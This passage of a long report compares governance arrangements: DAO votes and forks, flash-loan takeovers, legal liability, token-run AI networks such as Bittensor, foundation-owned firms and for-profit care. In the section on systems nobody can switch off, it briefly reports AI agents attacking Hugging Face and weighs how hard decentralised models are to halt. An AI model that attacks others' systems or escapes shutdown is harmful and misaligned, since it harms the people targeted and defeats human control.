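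Some Ethereum users thought the thief should keep the money, because investors had agreed to be bound by the code and the code allowed the withdrawals. Others wanted to rewrite the ledger. The Ethereum Foundation, which funds work on the blockchain, said that neither it nor "any other single entity" could make this decision (Wilcke, 2016, *To fork or not to fork*). On 20 July, new software moved about 12 million ether into an account from which investors could reclaim it. *Hard Fork Completed* (Buterin, 2016) reports that about 85% of miners, who ran the computers maintaining the ledger, adopted the change. Opponents kept using the old ledger, which survives as Ethereum Classic.

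The DAO's members could not have reversed the theft by voting, because developers had to write the change and miners, exchanges and users had to accept it. The Foundation was also more involved than it had suggested. Its software selected the new ledger by default, and within a week Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, announced that the Foundation would put its resources behind that version. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* quotes Paul Dylan-Ennis, a lecturer in Dublin, as concluding that "the social layer can ultimately overturn the technical one" if enough people agree.

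Unlike outvoted shareholders, the dissenters could keep using the ledger they preferred, because everyone who had owned ether before the split now owned it on both.

### Borrowed votes at Beanstalk

Beanstalk issued a digital currency meant to hold a steady value. Its rules let a two-thirds majority carry out an emergency proposal once it was 24 hours old. They also let people vote with tokens they had just acquired.

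On 17 April 2022, an attacker who had submitted a proposal to Beanstalk a day earlier took out a flash loan of about $1 billion. Lenders on a blockchain can offer such loans without collateral because the software cancels the whole transaction unless the borrower repays within it. In one transaction, the attacker turned the loan into voting rights, approved the proposal, took Beanstalk's money and repaid the lender. Other members therefore had no chance to vote against the proposal once the attacker had the votes. *SoK* puts the damage at about $182 million and the attacker's profit at about $76 million.

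The thief had gained control of Beanstalk by renting a majority of the votes for a few seconds. *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* (Morris, 2022) reports that Beanstalk's developers offered the thief a reward for returning 90% of the money. They also switched off binding token votes. Beanstalk Farms' *The Path Forward FAQ* (2022) explains that control would pass to a multisig with at least nine keyholders, drawn from the founders, the developers and the community. Members could still vote on Snapshot, but the keyholders would own the system. Nobody had planned to put this small group in charge, and Beanstalk Farms called the arrangement "sub-optimal and temporary".

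A simple defence against flash loans is to count only the tokens that people held before voting opened, and many DAOs do this. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (2025) attributes the attack to the lack of any such holding period. But the defence does not stop someone who buys tokens in advance and holds them until voting opens.

### Compound's treasury vote

In July 2024 an investor known only as Humpy and a group called the Golden Boys asked Compound's members to put 499,000 of the DAO's own tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product the group had designed. Earlier versions of the proposal had failed, but this one passed on 28 July by 682,191 votes to 633,636. The votes in favour represented less than 7% of Compound's 10 million tokens.

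Nobody had hacked anything, but critics accused the group of collecting votes to raid the treasury. Humpy said they had followed the rules. Pahari and colleagues use the term "governance attack" for takeovers that exploit the design of the voting system and would work even if the code had no bugs. The term is hard to apply because the software processes an attack in the same way as a vote won by an unpopular group, and people often disagree about which of the two has happened.

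The payment had to wait in the queue, which gave Compound's other large holders time to bargain. Humpy agreed to cancel the proposal, and in return the developers would work on a plan to share some of Compound's income with people who locked up their tokens. An organised minority had the votes to take the money but settled for less. It probably helped that Humpy owned a lot of Compound tokens, which would have lost value if other investors had concluded that anyone could take money from the treasury.

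### Who is legally responsible

If the members of a DAO haven't registered a legal entity, American courts have been willing to treat them as an association or a partnership, which gives a person harmed by the DAO someone to sue.

The founders of bZx, a trading platform, transferred control of it to a DAO, later called Ooki, partly in the hope that this would put it beyond regulators' reach. In 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued the DAO for running an unregistered trading business. It delivered the court papers through the help chat on the DAO's website and a post on its forum. Nobody came to court to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 Judge William Orrick gave judgment by default. He held that the DAO was an unincorporated association that could be sued like a person, fined it $643,542 and ordered its website shut down. Other judges may not give the ruling much weight because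 the case was uncontested.

Lido is a DAO that pools people's ether to earn rewards. An investor who had lost money on its tokens sued it and several investment firms that owned large amounts of them. In a contested ruling in November 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria decided that Lido could be a general partnership under California law. He let the claims against Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly go ahead because the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that they took part in running Lido. He dismissed the claims against a fourth firm because the complaint gave too little detail about its role. The judge took the plaintiff's allegations as true at this early stage, so his ruling doesn't establish that the firms owe anything.

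Partners can each be liable for all of a partnership's debts. Someone who owns $100 of tokens and votes regularly could therefore, in theory, face a claim for millions. Someone who never votes would have a better defence. This gives members another reason not to vote, and turnout is already very low.

Since July 2024, Wyoming has allowed a DAO with at least 100 members and a nonprofit purpose to become a decentralised unincorporated nonprofit association. It can then own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, and its members aren't liable for its debts just because they belong to it. It can run a business but cannot distribute the profits to members, though it can pay them reasonable amounts for work, including voting. Uniswap's members voted to set one up in 2025.

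This brings DAOs under the nondistribution constraint, the rule that Hansmann thought made nonprofits trustworthy. The constraint is incomplete, because members can still profit if the price of their tokens rises. The law also limits victims to recovering what the association itself owns, but it gives them and regulators a defendant with a name and an address, which many DAOs now lack.

### AI networks governed by tokens

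Weiss (2025) describes Bittensor as a decentralised network of AI projects. It consists of subnets, each of which sets a task such as training a model or answering users' questions. People who do these tasks earn newly created tokens, called TAO, based on how highly other participants rate their work. According to FalconX's *State of Bittensor*, TAO is the most valuable AI-focused token, worth about $2.4 billion in total. Bittensor brings in more than $17 million a year, according to the same report, but Anthropic spends more than that on computing in a few hours.

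TAO holders can't vote on Bittensor's rules. Bittensor's *Governance* page states, "There is no on-chain voting today." It explains that every upgrade needs two of three keys belonging to the Opentensor Foundation, and that Bittensor has removed an older system in which the largest holders formed a senate.

Whoever controls upgrades also controls a lot of money. Bittensor's *Releases* page lists upgrades in 2026 that changed which subnets earn new tokens and let subnet owners take up to a third of each payment. In August, one upgrade apparently made it cheaper to take over a subnet by locking up tokens, and the next made it more expensive again. The people whose income depended on these decisions had no vote on them, though the decisions may all have been sensible.

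This caused a crisis in April 2026, when Covenant AI, which ran three of the best-known subnets, left the network. Its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor "decentralization theatre" and accused its co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the three keyholders and making changes whenever he liked. The price of TAO fell from $332 to $254, wiping out nearly $900 million, according to BlockEden.xyz (2026), a company that sells blockchain services. Dare was not neutral, but the network's own description of its keys supports much of his complaint. Anthropic's founders have similar control over their company, but they had to describe it in a prospectus.

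A separate organisation controls the code. On 2 April the Foundation handed nine core software repositories, including the tools people use to connect to the network, to a new organisation called Latent 11. Supporters presented this as decentralisation, but BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Two-Front Governance Crisis* (2026) argues that it puts the network's only such software under one new organisation. Anyone can copy and change open-source code, but a rival version matters only if enough of the network adopts it.

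#### The planned voting system

Bittensor does have a plan to share control. Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, last updated in August 2026, sets out two stages:

1. Up to 20 approved people can submit proposals. Three reviewers have seven days to consider each one, and two of them must agree.
2. A group of at most 32 people then has between one and two days to object. Half of the seats go to the owners of the most valuable subnets, and half to the holders with the most tokens behind them. If at least 51% of the group votes no, the proposal fails. Otherwise it takes effect.

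This would be an improvement, since the three keyholders could no longer act alone, but control would still rest with a small group. If all 32 seats were full, it would presumably take 17 people to stop a change to complicated software, and they would have at most two days to understand the change and organise. The people who can propose changes and the three first-stage reviewers would owe their places to the process they control. Ordinary holders could influence the outcome only by moving their tokens, which affects who gets the 32 seats.

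Steeves has promised decentralised governance before the end of 2026, according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search*. Bittensor's list of releases, which runs to October and covers several upcoming upgrades, doesn't include the new voting system.

#### The alliance that lost a member

In 2024 three older projects, SingularityNET, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. SingularityNET runs a marketplace for AI services, Fetch.ai builds software agents, and Ocean's tools let people trade data. They agreed to merge their tokens into one and presented the alliance as a decentralised alternative to the big AI companies. But each project kept its own foundation or company, with its own staff and money.

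Ocean's foundation left the alliance in October 2025. Most holders of Ocean's token had already exchanged it for the shared one and couldn't take their investment out of the alliance. Fetch.ai's chief executive, Humayun Sheikh, accused Ocean of converting hundreds of millions of tokens meant for its community and selling many of them. Ocean denied wrongdoing. The dispute was between a few leaders over who could spend a treasury, and the shared token gave its holders no way to settle it.

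| | Bittensor | The alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Three keyholders approve upgrades; Latent 11 maintains the main tools | Each project's own developers |
| Money | Software pays out new tokens under rules the keyholders can change | Each project's foundation or company |
| Models | The team that runs each subnet | The project that builds them |

### How good are the models?

The most impressive model from a token network so far is Covenant-72B. Covenant AI's team finished it on Bittensor on 10 March 2026, a month before leaving the network. About 70 participants trained the model over the ordinary internet. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Conviction Test* (2026), it has 72 billion parameters (weights) and beat Meta's Llama 2 70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects.

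This was a considerable engineering achievement because computers that train a model together have to keep sharing what they've learned. Inside a data centre, machines share updates every few seconds. All 72 billion parameters, at two bytes each, come to 144 gigabytes, which would take more than three hours to send over a connection that uploads 100 megabits a second. Teams that train over the internet therefore let each participant work alone for a while and then send a heavily compressed update. Compressing it a hundredfold would cut the three hours to about two minutes.

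Covenant-72B beat Llama 2, but Llama 2 came out in July 2023. In capability, Covenant-72B was nearly three years behind the frontier, while the open-weight model Kimi was about three months behind. Someone who wants a powerful model that no company can switch off is therefore much better off downloading Kimi than waiting for Bittensor to train one.

Covenant-72B is also almost certainly too small for California's safety law, which has a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model of this size would have to be trained on about 230 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. If a network trained a model that large, officials would have to decide whether the developer was the team that designed the project, the participants who supplied the chips or the people who controlled upgrades. The design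 team is the most natural choice because it can be identified and knows what the model is for.

According to FalconX, Covenant's exit also raised the worry that successful teams may fund their early work with Bittensor's tokens and then leave for investors who value the teams more highly. Token networks evidently depend on scarce experts, as OpenAI did in 2023.

### A system that nobody can switch off

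Jones (2026) argues in *Is Decentralized AI About to Have a Moment?* that events have strengthened the case for these networks. In June 2026, an export-control directive took two of the world's most capable models offline everywhere in one evening. A model running on thousands of computers in many countries might well have stayed available, but the same would be true if the directive had been a justified response to an emergency.

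TAO Daily describes Bittensor's aim as a blockchain that is "harder to shut down, harder to control". The central difficulty with decentralised AI is that such a system would also be harder to shut down or control when people with bad intentions use it.

For now, Bittensor can still be halted. In July 2024, after thieves used a tampered software package to steal about $8 million of TAO, the Opentensor Foundation put the blockchain into a safe mode that stopped transactions. It could do this only because control was centralised. Such a network has not spread power very far, but someone can intervene, and a court can question them about it.

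Nobody can change the core software of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, because its developers gave up the ability to do so. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on the service in 2022, saying that criminals, including North Korean hackers, had used it to launder billions of dollars. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because software that nobody can own or alter isn't anyone's property. The core software had kept running throughout. Prosecutors could still charge the developers, but convicting them wouldn't stop the software.

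An AI system would be easier to stop than Tornado Cash in one way, because large models need expensive chips that somebody has to own, house and power. Governments could pressure data centres and the exchanges where participants turn tokens into money. This should work fairly well against a big training project, but less well against a finished model, which needs far less hardware to run and which participants in other countries could restart.

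The community could also try to stop a harmful system itself, as Ethereum's did after a theft in 2016. But that took almost five weeks, during which the thief couldn't spend the money, whereas OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over a weekend. Rewriting a ledger can return stolen money, but it can't undo an attack on a hospital or make people forget how to build a weapon.

There is currently little evidence that token networks spread power. The networks let strangers contribute work and earn money without anyone's permission, and researchers can use their public records to measure who holds the votes, whereas outsiders cannot examine the discussions inside OpenAI's board in this way. But a few large holders or keyholders usually control the important decisions, and they often face fewer legal duties than company directors do. Because the networks' models are so far behind those of the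 frontier companies, they currently do little to counterbalance those companies or endanger the public. Both could change if distributed training keeps improving, or if people use the networks to run powerful models trained elsewhere.

A network could give up most central control but keep a limited power to pause subnets in an emergency. Suppose it named seven people in different countries, any four of whom could pause a subnet for 72 hours. They couldn't take money or change code, and the subnet would restart unless members voted to extend the pause. If the network also registered under a law like Wyoming's, a court could ask these people why they had or hadn't acted. A pause wouldn't affect anyone who had already copied the model to their own computers, so the network would need to test the model for dangerous abilities before releasing its weights.

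## Companies owned by foundations or bound by mission agreements

Foundations have controlled large businesses in northern Europe since the nineteenth century. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) define an enterprise foundation as an independent, self-governing body that owns a company and has no owners itself. A founder usually gives it a controlling stake and a charter stating its purpose. Its board generally chooses its own successors, collects dividends from the company and gives away what it doesn't reinvest. Bosch, Maersk, Aldi and Tata all have such owners, according to *What Do We Know (and Not Know) about Industrial Foundations* (Thomsen, 2012).

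Foundation ownership largely prevents the loss of mission that can follow a takeover, because nobody can buy a foundation and its charter may forbid it to sell the company. But it also protects a bad foundation board, because no owner can dismiss it.

### Who supervises a foundation

Founders of a Danish enterprise foundation must irrevocably part with the assets they give it, under the *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (Retsinformation). The Danish Business Authority, a government agency, reviews each foundation's registration and supervises it afterwards, according to Philea's *Legal Environment for Philanthropy in Europe* (2024).

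Every enterprise foundation must also declare publicly whether it follows a set of governance recommendations. HjulmandKaptain's *Recommendations on Professional Foundations Management*, a law firm's guide, explains that ignoring a recommendation isn't an offence, but the agency may ask the board for its reasons and can sometimes order it to comply. A bill to amend the act, *Forslag til lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, includes a power to remove a director who has proved unsuited to the job but doesn't accept that they are unsuited.

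Denmark has a public agency that can question a foundation's directors and impose consequences. Anthropic's trust appears to have no such overseer. The Danish agency is probably better at catching directors who enrich themselves than those who honestly pursue a bad strategy. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* also warns that enforcement varies between countries.

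American law mostly stops private foundations from controlling businesses. In 1969 Congress limited a private foundation and its insiders to 20% of a company's voting stock in most cases. It was worried that rich families were using foundations to keep their companies while avoiding tax. A foundation that receives more as a gift usually has five years to sell the excess. If it doesn't, it owes a yearly tax of 10% of the excess stake's value, and eventually a one-time tax of 200%.

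Congress made an exception in 2018 that allowed the late actor Paul Newman's foundation to keep his food company, Newman's Own. To qualify, a foundation must own all of the company's voting stock, must not have bought it, and must ensure that the company's profits go to charity. Fewer than half of the foundation's directors may sit on the company's board. These rules don't apply to the OpenAI Foundation because it isn't classed as a private foundation, but it would fail the requirement about directors if they did.

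### How foundation-owned companies perform

Economists expected foundation-owned companies to be inefficient, because their boards answer to nobody with money at stake. Studies have generally found that these companies do about as well as others, or slightly better, on measures such as profitability and growth. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) reviews research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States. It concludes that foundation ownership is financially sustainable but depends on good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

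The most detailed evidence comes from Denmark. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* reports that, from late 2011, a team of 12 researchers worked with Denmark's statistics office and other bodies to map all of the country's enterprise foundations and the companies they own. One of the researchers, Steen Thomsen, said the biggest surprise was that these foundations last five times as long as other types of company.

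*Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) uses Danish data to compare foundation-owned companies with others. The foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term thinking in finance, investment and employment. Their longer survival is consistent with their lower debt, which makes bankruptcy less likely. But companies also disappear when buyers absorb them, so part of the difference in survival may only mean that foundation-owned companies are hard to take over.

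Selection is a bigger problem, because founders tend to create foundations after their companies have succeeded. Suppose 1,000 companies start in the same year and 500 fail within ten years. The founders of 100 surviving companies then give them to foundations, and over the next 20 years half of the foundation-owned companies and half of the other survivors fail. Of the foundation-owned companies, 50% reach the age of 30, compared with 22% of the other 900, which include the 500 early failures. Foundation ownership would appear to more than double the chance of survival even though it had no effect.

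Comparing companies of the same age would remove this effect, but not the effect of differences between founders. A founder who gives a company to a foundation instead of selling it may already have been unusually cautious, and may have built a company with little debt and loyal managers.

Thomsen and his co-authors advise policymakers and business owners to reconsider company ownership if they want long-term companies. This advice seems reasonable if the aim is a stable business. Enterprise foundations have an interest in such findings, and some pay for research on the subject, as the Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* describes. The more important limitation for AI is that survival, debt and profit don't measure whether a company kept to its founder's purpose, and an AI developer could be stable and profitable for decades while still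 being dangerous.

### Novo Nordisk's new board

Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the obesity drug Wegovy, has two classes of shares. The B shares trade on the stock market, and the A shares carry ten times as many votes. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns all the A shares through an investment company, Novo Holdings, and the foundation's charter forbids it to sell them.

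The A shares make up about 24% of the company's capital but carry about 76% of the votes, because each A share has ten times as many votes as a B share. The foundation also owns some B shares, which bring its total to roughly 77% of the votes and 28% of the capital.

In August 2025 Novo Nordisk appointed a new chief executive, Mike Doustdar, to revive sales of Wegovy. On 21 October its chair, Helge Lund, and six other directors announced that they were leaving. According to Lund, the board had wanted to add a few people with new skills while keeping some continuity, but the foundation, which controlled most of the votes, had wanted a more extensive change (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2025). On 14 November shareholders elected the foundation's candidate, Lars Rebien Sørensen, as chair (the company's statement lists the changes). The only directors who stayed were the head of Novo Holdings and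 four elected by employees.

The foundation's motives seem to have been largely commercial. Fortune (2025) describes a dispute over the pace of change, and neither side appears to have accused the other of neglecting patients or science. But commercial success is part of this foundation's mission. Its charter requires it to provide a stable basis for its companies' business and research and to support scientific, humanitarian and social causes, and dividends from Novo Nordisk help pay for its grants. It was therefore probably serving both purposes. It is much less clear what it would do if they conflicted, for example over selling insulin cheaply in poor countries.

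Novo Nordisk's foundation was able to use its power over the company's board because it had the votes, had no incentive to sell them and had replacement directors ready. It removed mostly outside directors, and the new chair had run the company from 2000 to 2016. OpenAI's board also had a valid legal power in 2023, but it used that power against a chief executive whom the staff were willing to follow to another company.

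This kind of control has a drawback. Sørensen already chaired the foundation when it nominated him, and Deccan Herald's *Who's on Novo Nordisk's board after major shakeup* lists him as not independent. According to Novo Holdings, he is supposed to serve for a limited period, and another member of the foundation's board was to replace him as chair of Novo Holdings. If the new strategy fails, the foundation will have to judge a board led by its own former nominee and chair. The other shareholders own 72% of the capital but don't have enough votes to remove him.

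### The sale that Pennsylvania stopped

The Hershey Trust controlled its chocolate company by almost the same margin. In 2002 it had 77% of the votes and 31% of the common stock, according to Fox News' *Trustees Contest Court Order Blocking Sale of Hershey Foods*. The founder, Milton Hershey, had given the shares to support a school for orphans, which by then housed and taught nearly 1,300 disadvantaged children.

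On 25 July the trustees announced that they had told the company to seek bids. The trade publication PLANSPONSOR reported that Hershey stock made up 58% of the trust's assets. If the share price had halved, the school would have lost 29% of its endowment. The chewing gum maker Wrigley offered $12.5 billion for the company.

Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a court to block the sale of Hershey Foods. He warned that a sale could cause a devastating loss of jobs and tax revenue, according to Levy's *Attorney general urges judge to block Hershey Foods sale*. The trust's lawyer argued that blocking the sale would interfere with the trustees' duty to the school. Fisher's deputy replied that the trustees also had a duty to the public.

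The judge barred the trust from making any agreement that could commit it to a sale. Most legal experts expected an appeals court to overturn this order, according to Convenience Store News' *Hershey Injunction Contested*, but the court upheld it. The trustees then settled and voted against selling, as Komoroski recounts in a law journal article.

The children probably did not gain from this. The law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff used share price movements to estimate that stopping the sale cost Hershey's shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust. Their estimate leaves out any harm a sale would have done to the town. But the trust also stayed exposed to a single company. Fortune (2016) reported that Hershey then made up more than two-thirds of the trust's investments.

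Fisher succeeded because he had the authority to go to court and acted before the trustees had signed a deal. Yet he mainly defended the jobs of people who could vote for him, while the trust's purpose was to educate poor children. The charter of Novo Nordisk's foundation makes the company's future part of the foundation's purpose, whereas Hershey's trustees could plausibly argue that selling the company was the best way to serve the trust's purpose.

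The school's former pupils had even less influence. Their association had complained to the attorney general that the trust was straying from its purpose, and he negotiated reforms. When he later agreed to change those reforms, the association sued, but the trial court dismissed the case for lack of standing, according to Quimbee's *In re Milton Hershey School Trust*. The judge in the sale case did require the trust to warn the attorney general of any future plan to sell. Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board* reported that he called its board members "distant and disconnected from the charitable interests they serve".

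### Ben & Jerry's and the limits of a contract

When Unilever bought the American ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, a merger agreement divided authority between the company's independent directors and Unilever. The directors had neither a majority of shareholder votes nor an attorney general to back them. The table draws on the agreement, which is attached to *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (Cohen, 2022), and on a later court filing by the directors and the company's charity, *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (Ben & Jerry's Foundation, 2026).

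| | Independent directors | Unilever |
|---|---|---|
| Main responsibility | The social mission and the integrity of the brand | Finance, operations and anything the agreement didn't give to the board |
| Chief executive | Could block decisions on new products, product standards, marketing and trademarks | Could replace the chief executive after consulting the board in good faith |
| Board seats | Held a majority and named their own successors | Appointed one director |
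| Shares | None | All |

The arrangement had no end date. "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock," the company's chief counsel at the time said, according to the filing. The directors say they used their powers to save a factory in Vermont and resist cheaper ingredients.

In 2021 the independent board of Ben & Jerry's decided to stop selling the company's ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever, the parent company, initially accepted this, but in 2022 it sold the brand's rights there without the board's consent. The board sued, and in a settlement that December Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and make several charitable payments.

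The dispute resumed after about a year. Ben & Jerry's directors accuse Unilever of blocking statements that called for a ceasefire in Gaza or criticised President Trump, and of forcing out the chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with them. Unilever denies censoring the company and says Stever resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026). The co-founder Jerry Greenfield left in September 2025, writing in a letter excerpted by Fortune that the brand had lost its independence.

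#### New rules for the board

In December 2025 Unilever separated its ice cream business into the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within days, Magnum introduced new rules for Ben & Jerry's directors, including a nine-year term limit that counted years already served. The limit forced out three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January six of the eight board members had gone, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026).

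Under the merger agreement, the owner could remove an independent director only if most of the independent directors asked for it in writing, which they hadn't done. The owners say the directors had become ineligible under lawful governance rules. Amending the agreement also required the written consent of anyone entitled to enforce the provision being changed. Magnum changed the company's bylaws (its internal rules) rather than the agreement.

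Magnum accuses Mittal of "abusive, discriminatory and unprofessional" behaviour, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). She is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation. If Magnum is right, the case shows a weakness of boards that choose their own members, since an owner needs some way to deal with a director whose colleagues protect her. But a complaint about one person doesn't explain rules that removed nearly the whole board.

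#### Who could enforce the agreement

On 21 August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the lawsuit's ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the directors' powers "do not include the right to sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's" (quoted in Inklebarger, 2026, *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever*). The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over payments that they say Unilever missed. The ruling was largely about who could sue, so it didn't settle whether Unilever had censored anyone.

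Five days later, Ben & Jerry's announced three new independent directors and a plan to replace its charitable foundation. Co-founder Ben Cohen says the appointments were improper, but the company says they follow the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*).

In an announcement published by Vermont Business Magazine, the existing foundation says it received more than $68 million from Unilever over 24 years and plans to suspend operations on 31 December unless it wins in court. Magnum says it remains "firmly committed" to funding the foundation, Harvey reports. But the foundation says Magnum's conditions include term limits for the foundation's trustees and restrictions on their criticism of the company.

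Customers don't seem to have punished Magnum for any of this. Ben & Jerry's sales grew by 9% in the first nine months of 2026, according to *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026).

The agreement gave the directors real influence as long as Unilever was willing to respect it. But the owner controlled the chief executive's job, the foundation's money and the bylaws, and once it wanted the directors gone, they had to spend years in court establishing which promises they could enforce.

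Special voting stock, which the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust both have, might have protected Ben & Jerry's independent directors better. Cohen and Greenfield could have asked for a share that carried no profits but gave those directors a veto over changes to the bylaws. Magnum would then have needed their consent to introduce term limits. Unilever might have paid less for the company or decided not to buy it, but the founders had far more bargaining power before the sale than their successors had 25 years later.

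## Hospitals, nursing homes, nuclear power and chemicals

Hospital patients usually can't tell whether their ward has enough nurses, and families choosing a nursing home often can't either, whereas Ben & Jerry's customers could taste the difference if the company switched to cheaper ingredients. If Hansmann's theory is right, a ban on paying out profits should protect people most in markets where quality is hard to judge. Comparisons of for-profit and nonprofit providers mostly support this, but the average difference is modest and there are many exceptions.

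### Deaths in hospitals and dialysis centres

A meta-analysis combined 14 American studies of adult death rates at for-profit and nonprofit hospitals, using data from 1982 to 1995. After adjustment for differences such as how ill the patients were, the risk of death was 2% higher at for-profit hospitals (95% confidence interval 0.3% to 3.8%). If 100 of every 1,000 patients die at nonprofit hospitals, about 102 would die at for-profit ones. Six of the studies found significantly lower death rates at nonprofits, one found significantly lower rates at for-profits, and seven were inconclusive. A separate study of 1.6 million births found that the risk of a baby dying around birth was 9.5% higher at for-profit hospitals (5.0% to 14.1%).

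The gap is also wider in dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. In *Comparison of Mortality Between Private For-Profit and Private Not-For-Profit Hemodialysis Centers* (2002), Devereaux, Schünemann and colleagues found eight American studies and pooled four of them to limit double counting of patients. The risk of death was 8% higher at for-profit centres (4% to 13%). Because 20% to 25% of American dialysis patients died each year, this implied about 2,500 extra deaths a year. *Mortality at For-Profit Versus Not-For-Profit Hemodialysis Centers* (2020) pooled nine studies published since 2001 and found that the odds of death were 7% higher at for-profit centres (4% to 11%).

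Nobody has randomly assigned patients to different kinds of provider, so other differences could explain these results. This is less of a concern for the hospital studies, because nonprofit hospitals tended to treat sicker patients and looked better once researchers adjusted for this. Any illness the researchers failed to measure therefore probably made the measured gap too small.

The evidence on dialysis is weaker. *Comparative mortality of hemodialysis patients at for-profit and not-for-profit dialysis facilities* followed patients between 1998 and 2003 and found similar death rates at both kinds of centre. *Confounders of mortality and hospitalization rate calculations* found that nonprofit centres' patients went into hospital about 4% less often after basic adjustments. The difference disappeared once the analysis also adjusted for region, how long the centre had been under the same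 owner, and whether patients had seen a kidney specialist before starting dialysis, which is largely outside a centre's control.

#### Hospitals that changed status

Another approach is to follow the same hospital before and after it becomes for-profit, which controls for anything about the hospital that stays constant, such as its location. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha did this in 2014 for 237 American hospitals, comparing them with similar hospitals that hadn't converted. The hospitals' finances improved after conversion, but they found no associated change in death rates, quality of care or the proportion of poor and minority patients, according to The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status*. Conversions in the 1990s had generally been associated with higher death rates.

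This is the best evidence against the idea that profit itself makes hospitals more dangerous. But hospitals that convert to for-profit ownership are often short of money, so a new owner's investment may have offset the harm from stronger profit incentives. The result is also weak evidence about hospitals that have been for-profit for decades.

A newer study, *Patient Outcomes and Nurse Understaffing in For-Profit Hospitals* (McHugh, Lasater and colleagues, 2026), compared 143 for-profit and 798 nonprofit hospitals using 2024 data. After adjustment, for-profit hospitals had about 5 more deaths within 30 days per 1,000 surgical patients, and 11 more per 1,000 patients with conditions such as pneumonia, stroke or heart failure. These gaps are much larger than the earlier pooled estimate.

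McHugh and colleagues attribute 40% to 45% of the extra deaths to nurse staffing. At the for-profit hospitals, 71% of nurses said staffing was unsafe, compared with 54% at the nonprofits. The for-profit hospitals could probably have afforded more nurses, since their average operating margin was 6.9% while the nonprofits lost money. This fits Hansmann's prediction that owners will save on things customers can't see. However, the study covers a single year and relies on nurses' opinions of staffing, and unhappy nurses may rate everything about their hospital poorly.

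Results also depend on which outcome researchers measure. *Hospital Financial Structure and Unplanned Rehospitalization Following Acute Myocardial Infarction* found that slightly fewer heart attack patients died during their first stay at for-profit hospitals (6.26% compared with 6.53%), but more of the survivors were readmitted within 30 days.

### Nursing homes

The evidence on nursing homes covers a wider range of outcomes. *Quality of care in for-profit and not-for-profit nursing homes* (Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues, 2009) reviewed 82 studies with results from 1965 to 2003. All statistically significant differences favoured nonprofit homes in 40 studies and for-profit homes in three. The table shows the pooled results for the four most common measures, where a ratio of 1 means no difference.

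| Measure | Nonprofit homes relative to for-profit homes | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More or better-qualified staff | 1.11 | 1.07 to 1.14 |
| Odds of pressure ulcers (bedsores) | 0.91 | 0.83 to 0.98 |
| Odds of physical restraint | 0.93 | 0.82 to 1.05 |
| Faults found by government inspectors | 0.90 | 0.78 to 1.04 |

Nonprofit homes do better on all four measures, but chance could explain the differences on the last two. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* reports an estimate by Comondore and colleagues that American nursing home residents would have about 7,000 fewer pressure ulcers if nonprofits ran all the homes.

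*Association of long-term care facility ownership and location on residents' mortality* (Rahja, Davies and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 205,079 people entering for-profit, nonprofit and government care homes in Australia, and matched residents with similar health and backgrounds. In their first year, residents of for-profit homes had a 13% higher risk of death than residents of nonprofit homes in cities and a 17% higher risk in regional areas near cities, with no difference in remote areas. In the regional areas, residents of government homes had a 20% higher risk of death than residents of nonprofit homes, so removing the profit motive evidently doesn't guarantee better care. The residents of these government homes went to hospital less often, which might mean that the homes prevented emergencies or that they were slower to send people for treatment.

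#### When private equity buys a home

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and try to sell them at a profit within several years. *Nursing home finances associated with real estate investment trust and private equity* reports that these firms had investments in 13% of American nursing homes in 2021, and that total wages per resident were 8% lower after they invested.

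*Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) compares 1,674 nursing homes that private equity firms bought between 2000 and 2017 with other for-profit homes. It therefore measures the effect of a stronger profit motive rather than the effect of for-profit ownership itself.

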